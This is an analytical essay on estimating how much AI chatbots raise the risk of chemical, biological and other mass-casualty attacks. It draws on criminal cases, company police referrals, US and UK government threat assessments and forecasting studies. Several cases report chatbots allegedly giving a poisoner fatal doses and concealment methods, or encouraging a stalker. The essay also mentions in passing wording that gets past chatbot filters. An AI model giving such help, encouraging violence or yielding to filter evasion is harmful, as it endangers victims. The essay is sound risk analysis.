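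Tests give a better picture of refusals than criminal cases do. Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,400 requests, modeled on real terrorism cases, to 27 AI models. About a third of the answers would significantly help a terrorist, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. Claude refused 89% of requests outright, though the group compared a paid version of Claude with the most basic consumer versions of its main rivals. The group also measured whether the answers went beyond what a quick Google search would find, which police statements usually leave out.

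### The poisoning case

The North Carolina case is the only one in the table that involves toxins. Police said a woman had put prescription drugs in her husband's drink after asking ChatGPT about dangerous drug combinations and three poisons, including ricin. The Independent reported this in *Woman used ChatGPT to research deadly drugs before trying to poison husband*, based on an officer's affidavit. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence.

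A man whose wife allegedly used ChatGPT to try to poison him is suing OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*, he alleges that she told ChatGPT she feared he would poison her, and that it then gave her information about fatal amounts and ways to hide a poison. OpenAI says it banned her and helped the police. No court has tested the allegation, so the case is weak evidence of intent. A chatbot also can't easily judge such a question, because a frightened spouse and a poisoner could type the same words.

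Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone made ricin. START's main database would leave out this case because it has no ideological motive.

### What the cases add to an estimate

The conversations are unusually direct evidence of intent. A state's leader may reveal a decision to only a few advisers, but some of these users spent months writing down what they wanted, with dates. In the Florida threats case, the man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. A deputy who read his messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including making written death threats, and received eight years' probation.

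People also lie to chatbots or fantasize. The same man told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Texas teenager who acted out school shootings with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of his school and a photograph of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and its employees know of no violence by him since. His messages sound at least as alarming as the descriptions of gun violence that led OpenAI to ban Van Rootselaar. He may never have intended an attack, or may not have decided whether to carry one out.

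The chatbot users in these cases include a soldier, students, an engineer and an occupational therapist, and most wanted to use weapons that people without scientific training already use. The cases are therefore poor evidence about the biologists and science graduates who matter most in Righetti's model.

Criminal cases point to a kind of help that Righetti's model leaves out. Righetti assumes that 26% of able graduates would also overcome practical obstacles, with or without AI. Livelsberger's question about an anonymous phone concerned such an obstacle. If AI raised that share to 39%, the yearly chance of an attack by a graduate in the AI scenario would rise from 3.4% to about 5.1%. One man's question doesn't show that AI has this effect, but trials that only measure laboratory work would miss it.

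Chatbots may also affect the attempt rate by encouraging people. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and that high-risk cases involving them are increasing out of public view (*The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence*, 2026). In a federal stalking case in Pennsylvania, prosecutors allege that ChatGPT encouraged the defendant, but they don't mention technical help, according to Landymore's summary of the indictment in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Violent Stalker, Court Documents Allege*. But loneliness and anger may themselves lead people to talk to chatbots more, and one of the specialists warned that individual cases don't prove that the technology causes violence.

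### Who is missing from the record

The public list contains people whom the police caught, or who died and left devices that investigators could search. Someone who deleted the conversations and escaped would not appear. The husband in the North Carolina case says his wife's handwritten notes included a reminder to "clear all convos". Someone could also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so no company would hold a log. Technically skilled attackers are probably more likely to do this, and they are also the people most able to make a CBRN weapon.

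A case is also more likely to make news if the chatbot helped. If it refuses, the plotter may give up or look elsewhere, and prosecutors have no striking conversation to quote. The most widely used chatbot will appear in the most cases, as Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, said when the Southport inquiry asked him about the number of cases involving ChatGPT. The list therefore can't show that one company's model is more dangerous than another's.

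The largest gap in the evidence from criminal cases is the number of harmless users who ask similar questions. Novelists, students, worried parents and people who have just watched a crime drama all ask about poisons. Suppose a million people ask about a certain poison in a year and 100 of them intend to use it. An automated filter that flags 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the others would flag 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then kept 80% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the harmless ones, 72 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones would remain. More than half of the people reported to the police would be innocent, even though both stages worked well. These numbers are invented because companies have not published real ones.

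Researchers cannot calculate uplift from criminal cases alone. If 30 attackers used chatbots, that could mean AI makes attacks more likely, or only that attackers, like many other people, now use chatbots to look things up. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many similar people used chatbots and did not attack, and how many attacked without using them.

### What AI companies can see

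Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies hold data on suspicious users that governments lack. Chat logs are a form of adversary intelligence, since they can show that someone is interested in a weapon before that person buys anything or tells a friend. They may also record use by states. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement.

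OpenAI's published reports on misuse mostly concern scams, cybercrime and influence operations. In October 2025 the company said it had seen no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). That finding was about malicious software, so it provides little evidence about CBRN weapons.

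In a lawsuit, a woman in San Francisco alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her former partner's account for "mass casualty weapons". The company suspended the account, then restored it after a human review, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. By January 2026 police had arrested the man over bomb threats and an assault. He had written many pages of supposed science and believed he had cured sleep apnea, so the reviewer may have been right that he was not building a weapon of mass destruction. He was still dangerous, but in a way that a filter for such weapons was not designed to detect.

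Until recently OpenAI referred only about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint, and some employees wanted it to refer many more. Its lawyers argued for users' privacy, and the company said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian legal scholar Michael Geist also argued against relying on police reports and wanted companies to be more open about their rules instead (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

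In a February 2026 letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible over the preceding months so that it could refer a user who never mentioned a target, method or date. She said that OpenAI would have reported Van Rootselaar's first account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a smaller number of serious cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

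The number of referrals then rose sharply. OpenAI said it made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is at least 800 a year, or 27 times the top of the earlier range. Violent users can hardly have become 27 times as common in a year, so most of the rise probably comes from the new criteria and closer monitoring. Referrals are therefore a poor measure of the attempt rate, because they can rise when company policy changes even if users' intent does not.

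The total is also far too small to be a count of violent users. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, 800 referrals a year would be 1.6 per million users, while the American homicide rate is 50 to 80 per million people. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has given no breakdown by type of threat, and that the two examples it linked to were the Brazilian threats and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any referral concerned a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on violence in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include.

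Companies also give governments information on request. Governments sent OpenAI 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, up from 309 in the previous six months, according to an earlier OpenAI report. These totals cover every kind of investigation. A government can usually make such a request only once it suspects somebody, whereas a company's filters can find people nobody suspected.

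Anthropic has published less about when it contacts the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company voluntarily referred two conversations within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to its chief executive, and that it has published no threshold for such referrals. Outsiders could not use OpenAI's totals or Anthropic's two cases to estimate how many people ask for help with a CBRN weapon.

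The referrals that have become public also leave out the chatbot's replies. In the Florida threats case, the police received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian man's lawyer says the same happened in his case. Such a record can show intent but not uplift, because it doesn't show whether the chatbot refused, repeated information that is easy to find online, or solved a problem the user could not. To help estimate misuse risk, a company would need to keep both sides of the conversation and compare the chatbot's answers with what an ordinary search would have found.

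### Could a bomb plot be a rehearsal for a biological attack?

Hersman and Nelson warn that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and argue that companies should therefore watch for more than pandemic weapons. They give no example of anyone who moved from one to the other.

If the claim is about technical skill, they weaken it in their own article by stressing that making a chemical weapon involves entirely different steps from making a virus. Someone who learned to mix an explosive would still have to learn to grow cells. The claim is more plausible for practical skills that could carry over, such as hiding purchases or finding wording that gets past a chatbot's filters, but none of the cases above shows anyone reusing those skills for biology.

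The claim could also be about intent. A person who wants to kill strangers with a bomb is surely more likely than the average person to want a biological weapon. But in START's records, most known changes of weapon went the other way, from CBRN weapons to conventional ones. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological agents before it succeeded with sarin. Bartkus, whose beliefs about human procreation come closest to those that might justify an epidemic, chose a bomb. He, Livelsberger and Van Rootselaar all died in their attacks, so only people who stopped earlier or escaped could use a conventional attack as a rehearsal.

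The cases cannot disprove the claim, because they are few and mostly concern people who had already chosen a weapon. The claim might be true in a weak sense. Suppose 100,000 users a year seriously explore chemical or explosive attacks, and ten of them later try to make a contagious virus. That rate, 100 per million, would be 10,000 times the one Righetti assumes for people without scientific training. The exploration would then be a valuable warning sign, even though the other 99,990 users were not rehearsing for a biological attack.

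A company could test whether people who ask about explosives or chemicals are more likely to ask about pathogens later by comparing users it had flagged for such questions with similar users it had not. Companies usually ban flagged users, though, which ends the record unless they recognize the person's next account. OpenAI failed to do that with Van Rootselaar. Its new plan to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence may prevent some attacks, but it would also shorten the records available for such a test. Hersman and Nelson's practical advice doesn't depend on the result, because people in these cases have already asked chatbots about explosives and poisons, which can kill even if those people never turn to pathogens.

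## What have governments published about AI and weapons of mass destruction?

Governments have published general warnings that AI could help people make CBRN weapons, but they have disclosed little about who is trying to use it that way. American intelligence agencies name states that probably have such weapons, and the British government gives rough probabilities of attacks, but neither separates out AI's role.

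### The American threat assessments

Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021 requires an annual report on threats to the United States, which ODNI publishes as the Annual Threat Assessment.

ODNI (2024) linked AI to weapons of mass destruction in a single phrase, listing "new chemical weapons" alongside deepfakes and computer viruses as possible unintended consequences of rapid progress in AI. It did not name anyone using AI to develop such weapons or estimate how likely such use was.

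The same edition's section on terrorism is more useful for setting a baseline. ODNI wrote that terrorists would "maintain an interest" in attacks with chemical, biological and radioactive materials. It also wrote that extremists were sharing instructions of "varied credibility" on social media for making toxic or radioactive weapons from widely available materials. Would-be attackers could therefore already find instructions without AI, though some were wrong. An AI system might help mainly by sorting the good instructions from the bad. ODNI did not estimate how often people who followed the instructions succeeded.

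The terrorism section of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) no longer mentioned this interest. In the chapter on China, ODNI wrote that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models to produce fake news and other deceptive material. A page later it wrote that China "most likely possesses" capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare, but it did not connect these capabilities to the language models.

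ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a separate section on AI and states that AI could aid "weapons and systems design". The phrase appears in a passage about the defense industry, targeting and uncrewed vehicles, so it probably refers to military equipment in general. In the section on weapons of mass destruction, ODNI warns that advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing could lead to novel biological threats. ODNI listed the same four fields in 2024, and neither list includes AI.

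Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, also discussed AI separately from chemical and biological weapons. In her prepared remarks to the Senate, reproduced in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she warned of AI in weapons design and, a little later, of advancing chemical and biological capabilities. Her one example of criminals misusing AI was a data-extortion operation in August 2025. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called that operation "China-run", but the prepared text mentions only "cyber actors". She may have added the attribution to China when she spoke.

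The 2026 edition dropped the mention of chemical weapons from its AI section, although Defense One found that the agencies treated AI far more prominently than in the two previous years. The omission more likely reflects a change of priorities than weaker AI systems, since Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against such weapons the year before. The edition opens with drugs, gangs and migration, and Gabbard said it followed the order of President Trump's National Security Strategy. The agencies may also have moved the subject into classified briefings or had nothing new to report.

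### Which claims concern states

The assessments are more specific about states when AI is not involved. In 2024 ODNI judged that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea "probably" kept the capability to produce and use pathogens and toxins. In 2026 it made nearly the same judgment about Russia, China and North Korea, but not Iran. It wrote separately that before the American and Israeli attacks of that year, Iran had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. ODNI did not explain why its statement about Iran changed from capability to intent.

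ODNI also wrote that most states with chemical or biological programs had developed them for tactical uses such as targeted killings, although some had pursued or expanded large-scale capabilities for the battlefield. North Korea was the only state it described as still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. The intended use and the type of agent affect the harm term of an AI risk estimate, because help with a poison for one dissident would add far fewer deaths than help with a contagious virus.

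Readers cannot see the evidence behind most of these claims. The exceptions are claims about past attacks. ODNI wrote that Russian intelligence services had used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018 and that the Russian military had used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine since 2022. Investigators outside the American government have examined victims and munitions from some of these attacks, but they have not been able to examine North Korea's pathogens.

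Even the standard terms of likelihood can mislead. ODNI wrote in 2026 that Moscow "probably will continue" to respect the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless its war with Ukraine changed significantly. On the agencies' scale, "probably" means 55 to 80%, which, taken literally, leaves a 20 to 45% chance that Russia would break the norm without such a change. The analysts surely thought the chance was much lower, so anyone who used that range in a calculation would badly overstate the danger.

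### The Department of Homeland Security's report

The Department of Homeland Security published a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in June 2024. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required it. The department finished the 24-page report in late April, according to MeriTalk reporter Dille.

The Department of Homeland Security warned that wide access to advanced AI might give attackers an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that the department also wrote that AI might affect the means, accessibility or likelihood of a successful attack. These three factors cover nearly every term in an estimate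 of misuse risk, but the coverage of the report gives no figure for any of them.

Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that the department still saw laboratory access as a hurdle for attackers. The department worried that cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. If so, the baseline for a person without a laboratory could rise even if AI models stayed the same. The report also covers AI's benefits, including its use in detecting and preventing attacks.

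According to FedScoop, the department blamed part of the danger on AI companies' different approaches to safety and their "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats. It made nonbinding recommendations for outside evaluation of models before release, credential checks for users of high-risk scientific databases, and standards for "unacceptably dangerous responses". The complaint about access matters more for baselines than the recommendations do, because in it the American government acknowledged in 2024 that some companies lacked the knowledge they needed to judge the threat.

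### Technical and expert reports

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the government. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, and he named biosecurity and chemical weapons among the priorities. That autumn it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on performance, cost, security and compliance with malicious requests. Such tests don't assess who would misuse a model.

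The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that AI made novices almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Hong and colleagues found a much smaller and uncertain effect on hands-on work, so an analyst who used the fivefold figure in the formula as the increase in an attacker's overall chance of success would probably overestimate the risk.

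The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review that governments commissioned from independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It does not state the governments' official views. The experts noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They found it difficult to tell how much practical obstacles still held attackers back. Because they relied on published research and company disclosures, readers can check their sources, but the experts could add little about secret weapons programs.

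Britain's *National Risk Register* comes closest to a published probability. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and it assigns each risk, including CBRN attacks, to one of five likelihood bands. The lowest band is below 0.2%, and the next three are 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5% and 5 to 25%. The bands let the government publish a likelihood without the intelligence behind it. The register does not estimate how much of the likelihood comes from AI.

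The table compares these publications. The last column gives the likelihood or measurement that each one attaches to its claim.

| Document | Date | Actor named | Claim | Confidence or number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, threat assessment | 2024 | None | AI could lead to new chemical weapons | None |
| US Department of Homeland Security, AI and CBRN report | June 2024 | None, only "malign actors" | AI may make attacks easier to conceive and carry out | "May" |
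| UK *National Risk Register* | 2025 | None | CBRN attacks are possible, with no separate estimate for AI | A band of likelihood |
| ODNI, threat assessment | March 2025 | China | The military plans to use language models for deception | "Probably" |
| US State Department, compliance report | April 2025 | China | It could use public AI tools in work with biological weapons applications | "Probably" |
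| UK AI Security Institute, trends report | December 2025 | None, tests on novices | AI helps novices plan the recreation of a virus | Almost five times as likely |
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | None | Companies could not rule out that models would help novices | None |
| ODNI, threat assessment | March 2026 | None | AI could aid weapons design | "Has the potential" |

The State Department's claim is the only one in the table that connects AI, a named state and biological weapons, and it concerns only what China could do.

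### Where governments and agencies disagree

ODNI's 2025 edition came out a month before the State Department's report, and its chapter on China did not draw the same connection. The two offices probably agree, because the law requires the head of American intelligence to agree with the State Department's report. They may have chosen to publish different parts of the same view. An outsider's impression of the Chinese threat would still depend on which report they read.

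American agencies have openly disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In the 2024 edition, ODNI reported that the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies thought the most likely origin was natural exposure to an infected animal. The Energy Department and the FBI thought a laboratory incident was most likely, for different reasons. The CIA and another agency could not decide. A year later, ODNI reported that the CIA now considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one.

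These agencies had years to study the question and presumably shared much of the secret reporting, yet they split three ways. The 2024 edition attributes part of the difficulty to conflicting reports and to assumptions that nobody could confirm. A single agency's view on whether a hidden laboratory is using AI would rest on less study and perhaps on fewer sources. Publishing the split helped readers see how uncertain the question was. The annual assessments rarely show such divisions on weapons programs, so readers can't tell whether "probably" reflects agreement or a compromise.

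### Laws that require assessments

Biden's executive order required the Department of Homeland Security to produce its report only once, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No executive order now requires the department to update its findings, and two years of new models have come out since. The Annual Threat Assessment has a firmer basis because Congress requires it by law, in Section 617, but ODNI still dropped a subject between editions.

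The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess and report on how terrorist organizations use generative AI, including to develop CBRN weapons, every year for five years. The House of Representatives passed the bill in November 2025. It then still needed Senate approval and the president's signature.

The bill would require the department to review actual incidents, which could supply some of the missing evidence on attempts. But it concerns terrorist organizations, so it would not cover states. It might also exclude a biologist who belongs to no group, the kind of attacker who accounts for most of the present risk in Righetti's model. The review would miss anyone the authorities had not noticed.

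### Why the public versions are vague

Secrecy is the most obvious reason these assessments give little detail. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who had helped draft such assessments wrote in a Fox News column that this type of report is highly classified. She described the 2024 edition as the unclassified version, which officials presented to congressional leaders in classified briefings. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. A sentence about a particular laboratory could expose an informant inside it, and a description of how someone used AI to solve a technical problem could help others do the same.

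The cyber sections show that a public text can become vaguer without any sign that the threat has faded. In 2025 ODNI named two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The 2026 edition names neither but still calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, so a count of named campaigns would be a misleading measure of the threat. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 edition's analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific ongoing operations.

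Public assessments can also leave out caveats. When the CIA announced its view on the origin of COVID-19 in January 2025, it said its confidence was low. Two months later, ODNI's assessment gave the CIA's conclusion without the confidence level. The CIA's public paper on Iraq in 2002 had dropped caveats in the same way. A public text can therefore contain less information than the classified one but sound more certain.

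The format also makes rare events easy to leave out. ODNI focuses on the most direct and serious threats of the next year. Righetti's estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic without AI is below the range of the agencies' lowest likelihood term, so analysts could accept it and still have no natural place for it in the document.

Agencies may also write vaguely because they know little. ODNI said in 2026 that technologies with both civilian and military uses make it harder for the agencies to detect new weapons work and follow its progress. If they published nothing about AI in North Korea's biological program, readers could not tell whether the agencies knew a great deal and were protecting a source or knew nothing.

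Silence in a public assessment is therefore only weak evidence that the agencies know of no threat. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the agencies know of a group using AI to develop a chemical weapon, and a 30% chance that they would mention such a group publicly if they did. If the next assessment doesn't mention one, her estimate should fall only from 20% to about 15%.

### Could any of them serve as a baseline?

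Published assessments can narrow the estimate of a state's baseline. The invented AI system from earlier gives a state 30 percentage points of uplift, or none if the state already has the weapon. Suppose the weapon is a traditional pathogen and ODNI judges the state "probably" able to produce and use such agents. If the state wants the weapon, there is a 20 to 45% chance that it still lacks this ability, so the average uplift is between 6 and 13.5 points. Without the assessment, the average could be anywhere from zero to 30.

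That is a gain, but it depends on treating "traditional" agents as a single weapon, when a state may be able to produce one pathogen and not another. The assessment also gives no probability for novel agents, which a state with an established program might most want AI's help with.

The assessments are less useful for terrorist groups. ODNI estimates that al-Qaeda has 15,000 to 28,000 members and Islamic State 12,000 to 18,000, or up to 46,000 together. If they tried to start epidemics at the rate Righetti assumes for people without scientific training, 0.01 attempts per million people a year, there would be one attempt about every 2,200 years. At a rate a thousand times higher, there would be one about every two years. Members of these groups are surely more willing to kill than the average person, but nothing in the assessment helps an analyst choose between these rates.

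ODNI's information about individuals is little help in estimating how often a biologist with a doctorate, the kind of person who matters most in Righetti's model, might try to make a virus. ODNI considers an attack by a lone offender the most likely terrorist scenario in the United States, and it reports that teenagers were responsible for a significant share of the Islamist plotting there in 2025. The one teenager it describes rammed a stolen vehicle into a police car and tried to stab the officer.

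The British register is the best candidate for a starting number on attacks. Each of its three middle bands spans a factor of five, while Righetti's range for the attempt rate among graduates spans a factor of a hundred. But the register's figure is for attacks on Britain, including small chemical ones, which are a different danger from a worldwide epidemic started by one person. An analyst could use it to check whether her total for all CBRN attacks on Britain was plausible, though she would still have to divide that total among types of attacker and decide how much of each share to attribute to AI.

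## Can former intelligence officials and forecasters substitute for classified access?

Former intelligence officials and forecasters can only partly substitute for classified access. Forecasters can quantify a risk when public evidence is limited to hints, and former officials can help a company judge evidence, but neither group can provide current classified information. Forecasters did well when researchers scored them against analysts with access to classified reports, but the questions concerned events very unlike a mass-casualty attack.

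### Forecasts of an epidemic

The largest survey on AI and biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, probably the same panel that supplied Righetti's survey figures on attempt rates. Of the specialists, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

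The researchers asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI models could do by early 2026, some of which included safeguards.

| Scenario | Median specialist's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
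| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but companies block attempts to get around their models' filters, and sellers of made-to-order DNA must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Based on these medians, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. The safeguards the institute lists include keeping the models' weights private, which not every company does.

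The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The median estimate is slightly lower for a world in which half of all non-experts could make influenza than for one in which AI does well on a test, although the influenza scenario sounds much more dangerous. The specialists may have doubted that people who could make the virus would want to, or their answers may be too rough to rank scenarios with such close estimates.

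The 0.3% baseline is twice Righetti's 0.15%, but they refer to different events. The institute's threshold of 100,000 deaths is ten times his, and its question also covers epidemics caused by states or terrorist groups. In its later survey, the institute explained that "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents. An analyst who wants the risk of attack alone has to guess how much of the 0.3% to subtract.

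### Two wrong guesses about AI

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

Taken literally, the median specialist's estimate for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how the institute later put nearly the same question to a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. By then o3 had passed the test, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The median was still 0.3%. The people were different, and some may not have known about the result. But the earlier panel seems to have named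 a test score that sounded alarming in advance and worried people much less once a model achieved it.

The new panel also predicted the result of Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices, before anyone outside the trial knew it.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
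| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that no difference between them was statistically significant.

One panel underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and the other overestimated how well it would do in the laboratory. Both errors concern capability, which researchers could check within a year, but nobody has been able to check the part of the forecast that depends on how many people would try.

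When the new panel learned the result of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory skill only about doubled their estimate of the risk, as one would expect if they think that skill is one of several obstacles or that many outbreaks would be accidents.

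The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less (one such outbreak in 20,000 years) and a quarter put it at 1% or more (one in a century). The range narrowed after panelists saw the trial result and each other's answers, but agreement reached by reading other people's guesses is weak evidence that they are right.

The earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows a similar disagreement between types of forecaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces the tournament's estimates of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. The superforecasters' median was 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, while the specialists' was 1.22% and 8%. Forecasters usually improve by debating their reasons, but the organizers did not let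 participants explain their answers to these questions. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they feared that written explanations could spread dangerous information. Forecasters without clearances can therefore face secrecy rules too.

### Did forecasters beat analysts with secret access?

The best-known evidence comes from a competition to forecast world events, run between 2010 and 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it with thousands of volunteers. In a November 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*, David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. Many people have since repeated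 the claim that superforecasters beat the analysts.

The 30% refers to Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that the project had beaten a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information "by 25 or 30 percent".

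technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, went back to the study behind the claim and found a more modest result. The winning entry was a formula. It gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Its data came from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, and the company that grew out of the project confirmed that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone. The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

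The formula therefore explains at least part of the lead. The tie between the two markets is more relevant to classified access, because it suggests that the analysts gained little from classified information on these questions. But analysts chose what to bet on, so a specialist in East Africa could have been guessing about the Russian currency. The market may be a better measure of how well intelligence staff forecast in their spare moments than of how well a specialist can forecast with the right file.

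The intelligence agencies' own prediction market ran on a classified network from 2010 until its funding ended in 2020, and 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it. Participants traded in points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the market had so little influence. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The most common explanations were bureaucratic politics, named by 60%, and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, named by 56%. Samotin and colleagues argue that such forecasts can complement traditional analysis but not replace it.

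### Five analysts against the market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested whether a classified prediction market was more accurate than intelligence agencies' written reports. The researchers posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports as questions on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than those estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

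The readers also gave their own forecasts before and after reading each report. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market...*, Mandel (2019) used these forecasts to reanalyze the data.

| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |
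| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

The five readers, each working alone, forecast about as accurately as a market of thousands of people. Readers whose own forecasts were poor also attributed poor forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five, so the reports' low score may reflect the readers' judgment more than the reports' accuracy. Mandel concludes that the study cannot show whether the market or the reports were more accurate.

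The data also do not settle whether reading a restricted report helps. Stastny and Lehner write that it did not make the readers more accurate on average, while Mandel's figures show their score improving from 0.194 to 0.150. The readers could use news that came out after the reports, so even a real improvement might have come from that news.

### The Canadian analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) reports much better results for analysts. David Mandel, a Canadian defense scientist, and Alan Barnes obtained the internal versions of reports by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. These versions gave a numerical probability for each forecast, and outside experts judged the outcomes. Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074.

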